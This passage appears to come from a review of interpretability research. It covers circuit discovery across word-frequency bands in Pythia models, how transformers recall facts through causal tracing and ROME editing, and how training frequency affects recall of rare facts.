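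To test an edge, ACDC needs a second prompt without the information that the task depends on. Here the second prompt replaces the repeated prefix with random words from the same band, so nothing indicates which word to copy. ACDC then sends the value from this corrupted prompt along the edge, leaves the rest of the current circuit alone and measures the change in the prediction. It removes edge e for good if

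KL(model, circuit without e) − KL(model, circuit with e) < τ

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of predictions and τ is a threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that imitates the model less closely. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose one threshold for each model, using prompts that mix all four bands in proportion to word frequency, and applied it to every band. A difference between bands therefore can't come from pruning one band more strictly than another.

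The mixed prompts also served as a fifth condition. For each condition, the team drew three new sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each. Five models, five conditions and three draws gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing only the circuit reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero in all 75 cases.

Extracting a separate circuit for each band matters because circuit discovery normally averages over all its examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this workflow returns a single circuit without testing whether the model processes all the examples the same way. A circuit extracted only from mixed prompts could have hidden a special route for rare words.

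### Differences between the circuits

The circuits look specialised at first. In the table, overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The last two columns group the low and medium bands as "rarer" and the high and very high bands as "commoner".

| Model | Edges kept: low band | Edges kept: very high band | Overlap: same band | Overlap: different bands | Rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
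|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 29.4% | 31.7% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 12.7% | 11.6% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410M | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 9.7% | 8.5% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In the four larger models, low-band circuits have more edges than very-high-band circuits. Two circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than two from different bands. Circuits also transfer better from rarer words to more common ones (scoring 92.1% in Pythia-1.4B) than from more common words to rarer ones (71.7%). These results could mean that there is a basic copying circuit to which rare words add something extra.

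The overlap figures are the weakest part of that case. Two circuits from the same frequency band of Pythia-1.4B have an overlap of only 0.385, and using circuits from different bands lowers it by just 0.019, so most of the difference between any two circuits is unrelated to frequency. The differences in circuit size are also not significant after correction.

Transfer is uneven partly because rarer words are harder for any circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits tested on the band they came from average 82.9% on the two rarer bands and 90.7% on the two more common ones. This difference accounts for about 8 of the 20 points. But when both are tested on rarer words, circuits from more common words still score 11 points lower than circuits from rarer words. The equivalent gap is 4 to 9 points in the 160M, 410M and 1B models.

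### Transfer efficiency

The next step is to find out what the differing edges do. For each model, Bayat Makou and colleagues identified a universal core, made up of the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added other edges from one condition's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition

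A value of 100% means the added edges help with all words equally, while a value near zero means they help only with the words they came from.

| Model | Core alone | With added edges: same condition | With added edges: other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 29.5% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 81% |
| 160M | 61.8% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 93% |
| 410M | 51.4% | 96.4% | 94.8% | 96% |
| 1B | 41.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 94% |
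| 1.4B | 12.4% | 87.9% | 85.6% | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the added edges raise accuracy by about 76 points on their own condition and 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in each model.

The added edges seem to include all of a circuit's edges outside the universal core, although Bayat Makou and colleagues call them "band-specific", meaning that they appear in only one condition. In every model, adding these edges raises accuracy to that of the full circuit, yet the team also reports that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. If the added edges do include everything outside the core, transfer efficiency measures how well a whole circuit from one condition works on the others.

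Efficiency is also an average over all directions of transfer, so gains in one direction can offset losses in another. This is how Pythia-1.4B can have an efficiency of 97% even though its circuits for more common words fall 11 points short on rarer words. If the core scores about 12% on those rarer words, as it does on average, the efficiency in that direction is roughly 84%, so most of the benefit still transfers, but less than the overall 97% suggests.

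A further test suggests that the shortfall doesn't come from a pathway used only for rare words. In the models above 70M, keeping all edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core lacked. Besides any appearance in the low and medium bands, each of these edges must appear in the high band, the very high band or the mixed condition, which consists largely of common words. The circuits for common words are probably pruned slightly more because common words tolerate the loss of more edges. Extracting these circuits with a lower threshold, until they matched the rare-word circuits in size, would test this explanation.

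Edges that really are unique to one condition look mostly like noise. Only 1% to 2% of them recur in all three extractions from the same band, compared with 57% to 82% of the universal core. They also score 0% on their own, but this is weaker evidence, because even useful additions to a copying circuit would fail without the rest of it. The heads that do the copying are in the core. In Pythia-1.4B, the core includes all 25 heads that attend strongly to the position of the answer, as induction heads do.

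Circuits still have a small advantage on their own condition, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which is statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the choice of ablation, because it disappears when they set the excluded edges to zero instead of using values from corrupted prompts. But zeroing so many edges lowers accuracy to below 0.4% in the three largest models, which leaves almost nothing to compare. When the excluded edges are set to average values, the advantage in those three models grows to 5 to 7 points, though it varies too much to be significant. The cause of the advantage is therefore still unclear.

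### Why different circuits can do the same job

Suppose a model sends the same signal along two edges, X and Y, and needs only one of them. If ACDC tests X first, removing X changes little, so ACDC discards it. Y is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. With a slightly different set of prompts, X might look a little more important, and ACDC would then keep X and discard Y. The two circuits differ even though the same model solves the task in the same way.

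When circuits are extracted repeatedly from Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recur in all three circuits from the same band. Yet a circuit extracted from one draw of prompts works about as well on another draw as on its own, with an average accuracy ratio between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, circuits with no overlap can exist for the same task.

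The edges that vary between bands also tend to be borderline choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with a second method, EAP-IG, which estimates importance from gradients. Of the edges unique to one condition, 59% to 84% would be left out of an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of universal edges. EAP-IG circuits share only some of their edges with ACDC circuits, but they too show no consistent benefit from matching the circuit to the band, and the largest benefit was 4.6 points. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy, so it is more a check on the result than a better way of finding circuits.

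One remedy is to rely only on components that recur across circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts a circuit for each input and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits.

How researchers test a circuit also affects whether they notice these differences. For example, an attention head might feed a later MLP and 40 other components, with only the connection to the MLP included in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only that connection, while source-level evaluation keeps all 41 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. Most earlier circuit studies used source-level evaluation or something close to it.

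Pythia-1.4B's universal core scores 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. Researchers who used only the source-level score would conclude that the core was nearly complete, when much of that score depended on unselected connections. They would also find it hard to detect specialisation, since circuits for different bands could use the same unselected connections. The comparisons between bands described above all use the stricter edge-level test.

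### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested for separate computations without using circuits. They took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. If the two bands use compatible representations, the model should give the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

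This is weaker evidence than it appears. The team reports results for the layer where swapping worked best, which is the last layer in the 70M, 160M and 410M models. The final residual stream at that position determines the prediction, so replacing it must reproduce the other prompt's answer, whatever computation came before. Only the 1B and 1.4B models have any layers after the swap, and each has just two. The results for those models show that the last two layers can read an answer from any band, but they are little evidence of whether the model found the answer in the same way for every band. Testing that would require swaps in the middle layers, where the search for a match takes place.

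Frequency also has one clear effect inside the models. In all five, predictions settle at a later layer for rarer words. The logit lens shows this by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Predictions for the low-frequency band settle less than half a layer later than those for the very high band in Pythia-70M, but about 7 layers later in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. A version of the lens calibrated separately for each layer gives a delay of about 5 layers in Pythia-1.4B.

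The cause of the delay is unknown. The same circuit might build up a weaker signal more slowly for rare words, or later layers might contribute something extra. The team found that neither embedding length nor the shares contributed by attention and MLPs explain the delay.

### The positive control and a second task

The positive control is the artificial task described earlier, in which a cue determines whether a small transformer should copy or recall a memorised answer. Six of the ten models trained on it learned both rules and used separate components for them. In these six, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between rules was about −6%, so edges from one rule's circuit did not help with the other, whereas transfer efficiency between frequency bands was never below 81%.

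The control shows that the method detects a complete split between attention and MLPs. But a rare-word mechanism would more plausibly be a modest addition to a shared circuit, and the control doesn't show that the method would detect such an addition.

Two variants of the copying task provide some further evidence that there is only one mechanism. In the first, the target comes before the prefix instead of after it. Pythia-160M never gets this right, and in 94% of cases it predicts the word that followed the prefix, as an induction head would. In the second, the team removed the filler. The resulting circuits overlapped slightly less than circuits from different frequency bands in the same model, but transfer efficiency was still 97%. ACDC thus produces different-looking circuits even when the change to the task is unrelated to frequency.

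The team repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement. The model reads a phrase such as "The curtains near the scaffold" and must prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearer noun is singular. Both nouns come from the same frequency band, and word lengths are matched across the low, medium and high bands. Transfer efficiency across these three bands was 94% to 99%. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered essentially all of a circuit's accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model with a significant own-band advantage (1.9 points).

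Two of the apparent signs of specialisation did not carry over to the agreement task. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better in the opposite direction, from more common nouns to rarer ones. The cause of these patterns in copying is therefore not a general feature of how Pythia handles rare words. However, the agreement task tests rare words only as inputs, because the answer is always one of two very common words, so it provides no evidence about how a model produces a rare word.

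### What the comparison could have missed

The team estimates that the transfer test has an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could easily miss a smaller effect, or a larger one limited to a few words.

The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions. ACDC keeps or removes an edge for the whole prompt, so if the model used a connection at one position for rare words and at another for common words, both circuits would contain the same edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by estimating how much each shared edge matters at each of the last five positions. Differences between frequency bands were slightly larger than those between repeated draws from one band. The excess was statistically reliable but amounted to only one or two percentage points of an edge's total importance. No one has yet tested whether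 it affects the model's answers.

The range of frequencies is narrow too. Even the rarest words, in the very low band, occur more than 100,000 times in the training data. The team analysed this band without matching for length and got similar results, with a transfer efficiency of 92% to 96% in the four larger models. A token that occurs a few hundred times might behave differently, as might the barely trained tokens that cause glitches. The prompts also never place a rare word among common ones, which is how rare words normally appear.

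The most important gap is that these circuits treat each MLP as a single unit, so the comparison can't confirm or refute the existence of plateau neurons. There is some reason to look inside the MLPs. In a typical layer, more than 60% of MLP neurons receive measurably different input for different bands, though many of the differences may be too small to matter.

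## How transformers recall facts

In the copying tasks, the answer was always in the prompt, but a model that completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" has to get the answer from its weights. Researchers have studied this kind of recall closely since 2022, mostly with well-known people and places. Their findings describe how models ordinarily recall facts, and any specialised circuit for rare facts would have to work differently.

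### The three-stage account

Suppose the tokenizer splits the name into "Angela" and "Merkel". On the standard account, attention heads in early layers first copy information about "Angela" to the position of "Merkel", which then represents the whole name. MLPs in early and middle layers add attributes the model has learned to associate with Merkel, such as "German", "chancellor" and "Berlin", to the residual stream at that position. Attention heads in later layers then move the attribute needed to complete the prompt to the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction.

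This account developed over about two years. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that MLPs have a decisive effect at the last token of the name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) showed that these MLPs add many attributes at once and that attention heads usually extract the relevant one. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that extraction combines several partial answers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) attributes the first stage, gathering the name at its last token, to a 2023 analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues.

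*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a simplified example of how an MLP can store a fact, which also works for Angela Merkel. Suppose one neuron's input weights match both "Angela" and "Merkel". Each name adds 1 to the neuron's input, and the neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or zero if it doesn't. Either name alone gives zero, while both together give 0.5. The MLP then adds 0.5 times the neuron's output vector to the stream. If that vector points partly towards "German" and partly towards "politician", the model has recalled two facts. In real models one neuron rarely stands for one name, but weights can link directions that span many neurons in the same way.

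### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find the internal states that carry a fact. It compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the name, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays but one internal state gets its clean value back.

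The indirect effect of a state is how much of the answer's probability it restores:

indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and the state restored) − P(answer, with noise)

In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15 of 48. At the same position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. States at the end of the prompt were also important, and attention matters more there. This was less surprising because the model makes its prediction at that position.

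A state could have a large effect just by carrying the name forward to the place where the model looks up the fact. To locate the lookup, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at the same position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLPs in between evidently turn a representation of the name into one that supports the answer.

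### Adding attributes and extracting one

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, using only facts that the model already completed correctly. Their main method, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another over several consecutive layers. Stopping the last position from attending to the name lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about which fact is needed before it receives the answer from the name.

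To see what the residual stream contains at the name's position, the team applied the unembedding to it and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Joe Montana" in GPT-J, these include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The team then measured what share of the 50 were among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. It was 4% for the average of the name's input embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

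Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the name's position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing can do unrelated damage, as it did to the induction circuit that Fittschen and colleagues studied, so the 88% may overstate the role of MLPs. But MLPs also had the larger role in causal tracing, which sets nothing to zero.

The team then looked at what each layer's attention adds at the last position. In GPT-2 XL, attention in at least one layer promoted the model's answer more than any other token for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. At the name's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than pass on the strongest attribute there.

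Some of the knowledge may be stored in the attention heads themselves. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of a single head linked one of the name's tokens to that answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, and the most frequently involved heads each held hundreds of them.

The stages can also overlap. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the position of "Merkel" can attend to "mother tongue" while the MLPs are adding attributes. It can't do this in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", because those words come after the name. Hochman and colleagues compared the two orders in newer models and found no strong trend, but few of their prompts put the name first.

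### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B recalls facts through a looser process than a lookup table, which would use "Merkel" and "mother tongue" together to find "German". They calculated how much each attention head adds directly to a token's score, and how much of that comes from the name and how much from the words that state the relation.

"Summing Up the Facts" calls an attention head a subject head if its contribution from the name is more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse is true. Mixed heads draw on both. Subject heads promote the same attributes whatever the prompt asks. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads promote a whole category, such as sports or countries, largely regardless of the person. The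 MLPs at the last position also mostly promote a category regardless of the person.

The table shows with invented numbers how these contributions could produce the right answer for Merkel.

| Contribution from | German | Berlin | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| MLPs at the last position | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total score | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

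"German" is tied with another token in every row, but its total is clearly the highest. If these were the only three tokens, its probability would be 82%.

Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the heads' roles may be less distinct there.

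### Tracing a fact and editing it

If MLPs store facts, changing an MLP's weights should change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the MLP's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the name. To make the model answer "French" for Merkel, ROME first searches for an MLP output v* that would produce this answer. It then adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that

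(W + Δ)k* = v*

where k* is Merkel's key. Among the changes that satisfy this equation, ROME picks the one that least disturbs the values for other keys.

The team tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine". After the edit, the false answer was more likely than the correct one for essentially every fact, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the correct answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits to the middle layers, which causal tracing had also highlighted, carried over best to rephrased prompts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same method to a model without attention.

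This agreement between tracing and editing holds on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it also holds for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J recalls correctly. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. But at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero.

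The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The team also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

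Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies the states that carry a fact when the model recalls it, while editing identifies places where a change can override the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. An edit can succeed in a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and a large enough addition outweighs the others. ROME's success therefore shows that an MLP can store a fact, but is only weak evidence of where the model stored it before the edit.

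### The layers a name has to pass through

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers must process a name before the model can answer. They ran 2,000 prompts on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Every prompt had a one-token answer that the model got right.

They first find the layer after which the name needs no further processing. To do this, they freeze the residual stream at the name's position after a given layer, so that later layers can't change it. If the model still answers "German", those layers didn't need to process the name. In the paper's worked example, this first succeeds at layer 9, counting from 0.

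The second step looks for layers before that point that the name can skip. The researchers feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with activations from a matching prompt that has a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so that jump is too long. Jumping to layer 4 preserves "German", so layer 4 is added to the path. From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. The search repeats this until the name needs no more processing.

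The result is a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer and from which the search could remove no more layers. To look for other paths, the team reran the search and let the path end at any layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean final layer of main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
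| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean final layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths include the embedding, so on average a name passes through about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A single layer is rarely enough. The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous, which fits Qwen better than Llama, because two thirds of Llama's main paths don't skip any layers.

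An alternative path can share some layers with the main path, though it generally uses deeper ones. When the team joined the start of a main path to the end of its alternative, at least one such combination worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. The search takes the longest jump available at each step and doesn't try every set of layers, so it probably misses other paths.

Further tests suggest that adding attributes and extracting one are not entirely separate steps. In one test, later layers received the finished representation of Merkel, while all earlier layers held activations for Bill Gates. Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. For those facts, later positions must also read the name while it is still partly processed. About 15% of all paths needed the first layer to pass on correct information about the name, which surprised the researchers,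 who did not expect the model to have worked out the answer so early.

It is also unclear how fully the model must combine the tokens of a name before it can recall facts about it. The team tried to decode the full name from its last token at each step of the path, by inserting the activation into a prompt that asks the model to describe it. This worked at one or more steps on only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The method may miss names that the model represents in another form.

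Hochman and colleagues are unsure whether models normally use the alternative paths. Their experiments show that the layers on these paths can do the job when an intervention forces them to, but this capacity may be a useless leftover from training. One of their checks adds to the doubt, because it shows that the location of an alternative path depends partly on the method used to find it. When they filled the skipped layers with the latest state of Merkel's name instead of Bill Gates activations, the main paths barely changed, but the alternative paths ended much later, at layer 17.73 on average in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen.

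The paper offers an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If a name needs several steps of processing, an edit can work by changing any necessary step, regardless of where the model stores the fact. This is plausible, but the team didn't edit any facts to test it.

### Differences between model families

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using samples of 100 facts. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs at the last token of the name generally had the largest effects, as in the original work. In Qwen2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models that started from Qwen, early attention also had a large effect. The paper concludes that Qwen models depend more on early attention than on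 MLPs.

A second test suggests the opposite. Like Meng and colleagues, the team restored a clean state while keeping one component's output at its corrupted value. They did this in the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
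| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the Qwen models look like Llama. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one layer's attention is corrupted. They therefore set attention outputs at the name's last token to zero in five consecutive layers and checked how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Doing this in the early layers substantially reduced that number in the Qwen models.

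The results may be compatible. Suppose early attention identifies the name and MLPs then add its attributes. Restoring clean attention outputs would give the MLPs the right name, removing attention from five layers would prevent them from receiving it, and corrupting the MLPs would still destroy the answer. If so, Qwen models differ mainly in how they put the name together, and their MLPs may store facts much as other models' do. The pattern also appeared with one-token names, so it can't come only from combining the parts of a name. But attention can also carry information from a position to itself, so early attention could still help to represent a one-token name.

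The division between families isn't perfect either. Llama-3.2-3B depended strongly on early attention in the zeroing test, and one DeepSeek model that started from Qwen gave inconsistent results. MLP width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not individually explain the differences. Choe and colleagues suggest that these features interact with one another and with training.

### Facts that change with the year

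Some facts, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for, depend on the date. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts that begin with a year in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. The correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, it is "Juventus". They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts for which the model gave different correct answers for different years.

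The year affects the answer by two routes. In one, the tokens of Ronaldo's name attend to the year in early and middle layers, so the model's representation of him depends on the year. The team copied this representation from the prompt for one year into the prompt for another. For example, copying the 2020 representation into the 2010 prompt would raise the score of "Juventus", lower that of "Real Madrid", and change the scores of his other clubs little. Adding the average difference between the two years' representations, calculated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the model does more than attach a general "2020" label to the name.

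On the other route, the last position attends to the year directly from the middle layers onwards. Transferring only this signal from one prompt to the other recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the prompts in how strongly the model preferred one answer. The transfer recovered almost nothing when the team held the MLPs at the last position to their outputs from before the transfer. These MLPs evidently turn the year into a preference for a club, so some time-dependent recall happens after information has left the name.

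To see how the routes combine, Niwa and colleagues blocked all attention to the year and then reopened one route or both. They measured each gain as the increase in the correct answer's score relative to a competitor's. If the routes work in parallel,

gain from the name route + gain from the direct route ≈ gain from both

The two sides differed by less than 5% in three models and by 7% in the fourth. Each route supplies part of the preference for the right answer, and weakening the name route did not make the direct route stronger. This differs from the redundancy in Hochman's experiments, where either path is enough to produce the answer.

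Of the prompts that at least one route helped, both routes helped 73% to 82%, though this fell to between 42% and 66% when the team required a larger gain. For political offices, 64% to 75% of the combined gain came through the name, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 46% for sports teams. Niwa and colleagues stress that a route is a path that information takes and doesn't imply a separate set of components. The results come from one English prompt format, which puts the year before the name. If the year came after the name, the name's tokens couldn't attend to it.

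### Whether a stage, a layer or a single fact is specialised

The strongest case for specialisation concerns a stage of processing in the early and middle layers. Causal tracing, attention knockout and the minimal paths all indicate that these layers do necessary work at the last token of the name. But these experiments used only factual prompts. To show that the stage is selective for facts, researchers would need to disrupt the same layers on comparable prompts that require no stored fact and find much less damage. The same MLPs process every token of every text, so they presumably do much else.

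Individual layers look much less specialised. Recalling one fact usually takes several layers, other layers can often substitute for them, and ROME can overwrite a fact in almost any layer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

ROME can change what a model says about Pierre Curie while leaving its answers about most similar people unchanged, so in one sense a single fact has a distinct trace in the weights. This doesn't show that the fact has its own neurons, since ROME's edit uses a pattern across a whole layer. Meng and colleagues also tested Knowledge Neurons, an older editing method that selects the neurons that seem most responsible for a fact and changes their output weights. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for only 28.7% of facts, compared with 22.2% with no edit. This is only weak evidence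 that no such neurons exist, because the method may have chosen the wrong neurons or changed them badly.

Some attention heads specialise more broadly, in a kind of attribute, and each works for every person or place to which that attribute applies. Chughtai and colleagues found one that extracts "basketball" but no other sport, and another that promotes both sports and countries. None of the studies compared facts that the training text states often with facts it states rarely. Most kept only facts that the model already recalled correctly, which favours well-known facts.

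## Facts about rarely mentioned people and things

A model that correctly names Angela Merkel's mother tongue may fail on the same question about a minor regional politician. It could use the same three stages of recall for both people, with a weaker signal for the lesser-known one. Or it could handle unfamiliar people with components it doesn't use to recall facts about Merkel.

### How recall depends on training frequency

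In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two sets of factual questions. They counted a document as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. On one set, the open 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts overstate how often the training documents state each fact, because only a third of a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

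People who had the source text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that had previously had many of them, so the documents themselves were improving recall. The team estimated that, with training sets of the size common in 2022 (a few hundred billion tokens), a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively.

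Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of frequency and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how closely each reference matched a real publication. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the scores roughly followed

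quality = logistic(α log P + β log S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and the logistic function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variance across four model families and 74% to 94% within each family. On average, ten times as many publications added about 0.08 to the score. Ten times as many parameters added 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four families.

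Smith and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts' vectors overlap and interfere. With N dimensions, the typical interference is about 1/√N, and the model recalls a fact only if its signal is stronger than that. With 10,000 dimensions the interference is 0.01, so the model could not recall a fact with a signal of 0.005. With a million dimensions the interference is 0.001, and the model could recall it. Rare facts need no mechanism of their own, because frequency strengthens the signal and size reduces the interference. The team acknowledges that other explanations could fit the data equally well. The number of publications is also an imperfect measure of frequency, because a larger field gives the model more references to choose from.

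### Stored facts that models fail to retrieve

A model might fail on a rare fact because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two of which reversed the fact by giving the answer and asking for the subject. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

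| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The gap between popular and obscure pages is 5 points for storage and about 21 points for direct recall. Letting the model reason before answering reduces the recall gap to 12.5 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models have stored most rare facts but struggle to retrieve them.

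However, the storage test is much easier than the recall test. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, both with about 100 words of helpful context, but as recalled only if the model passes all four questions. A weakly learned fact would often pass the storage test and fail the recall test, even if storage and retrieval were a single process that varied only in strength. The facts are also not extremely rare, since even the least-viewed pages are on Wikipedia, which most training sets include.

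In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the internal states of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters when the models gave wrong answers. In a substantial share of cases, the first token of the correct answer was decodable from the middle layers, but another token had a higher score at the end. Removing the direction associated with frequency from the final state rarely brought back the correct answer, which suggests that these errors were not usually caused by the bias towards common tokens that token-frequency neurons adjust.

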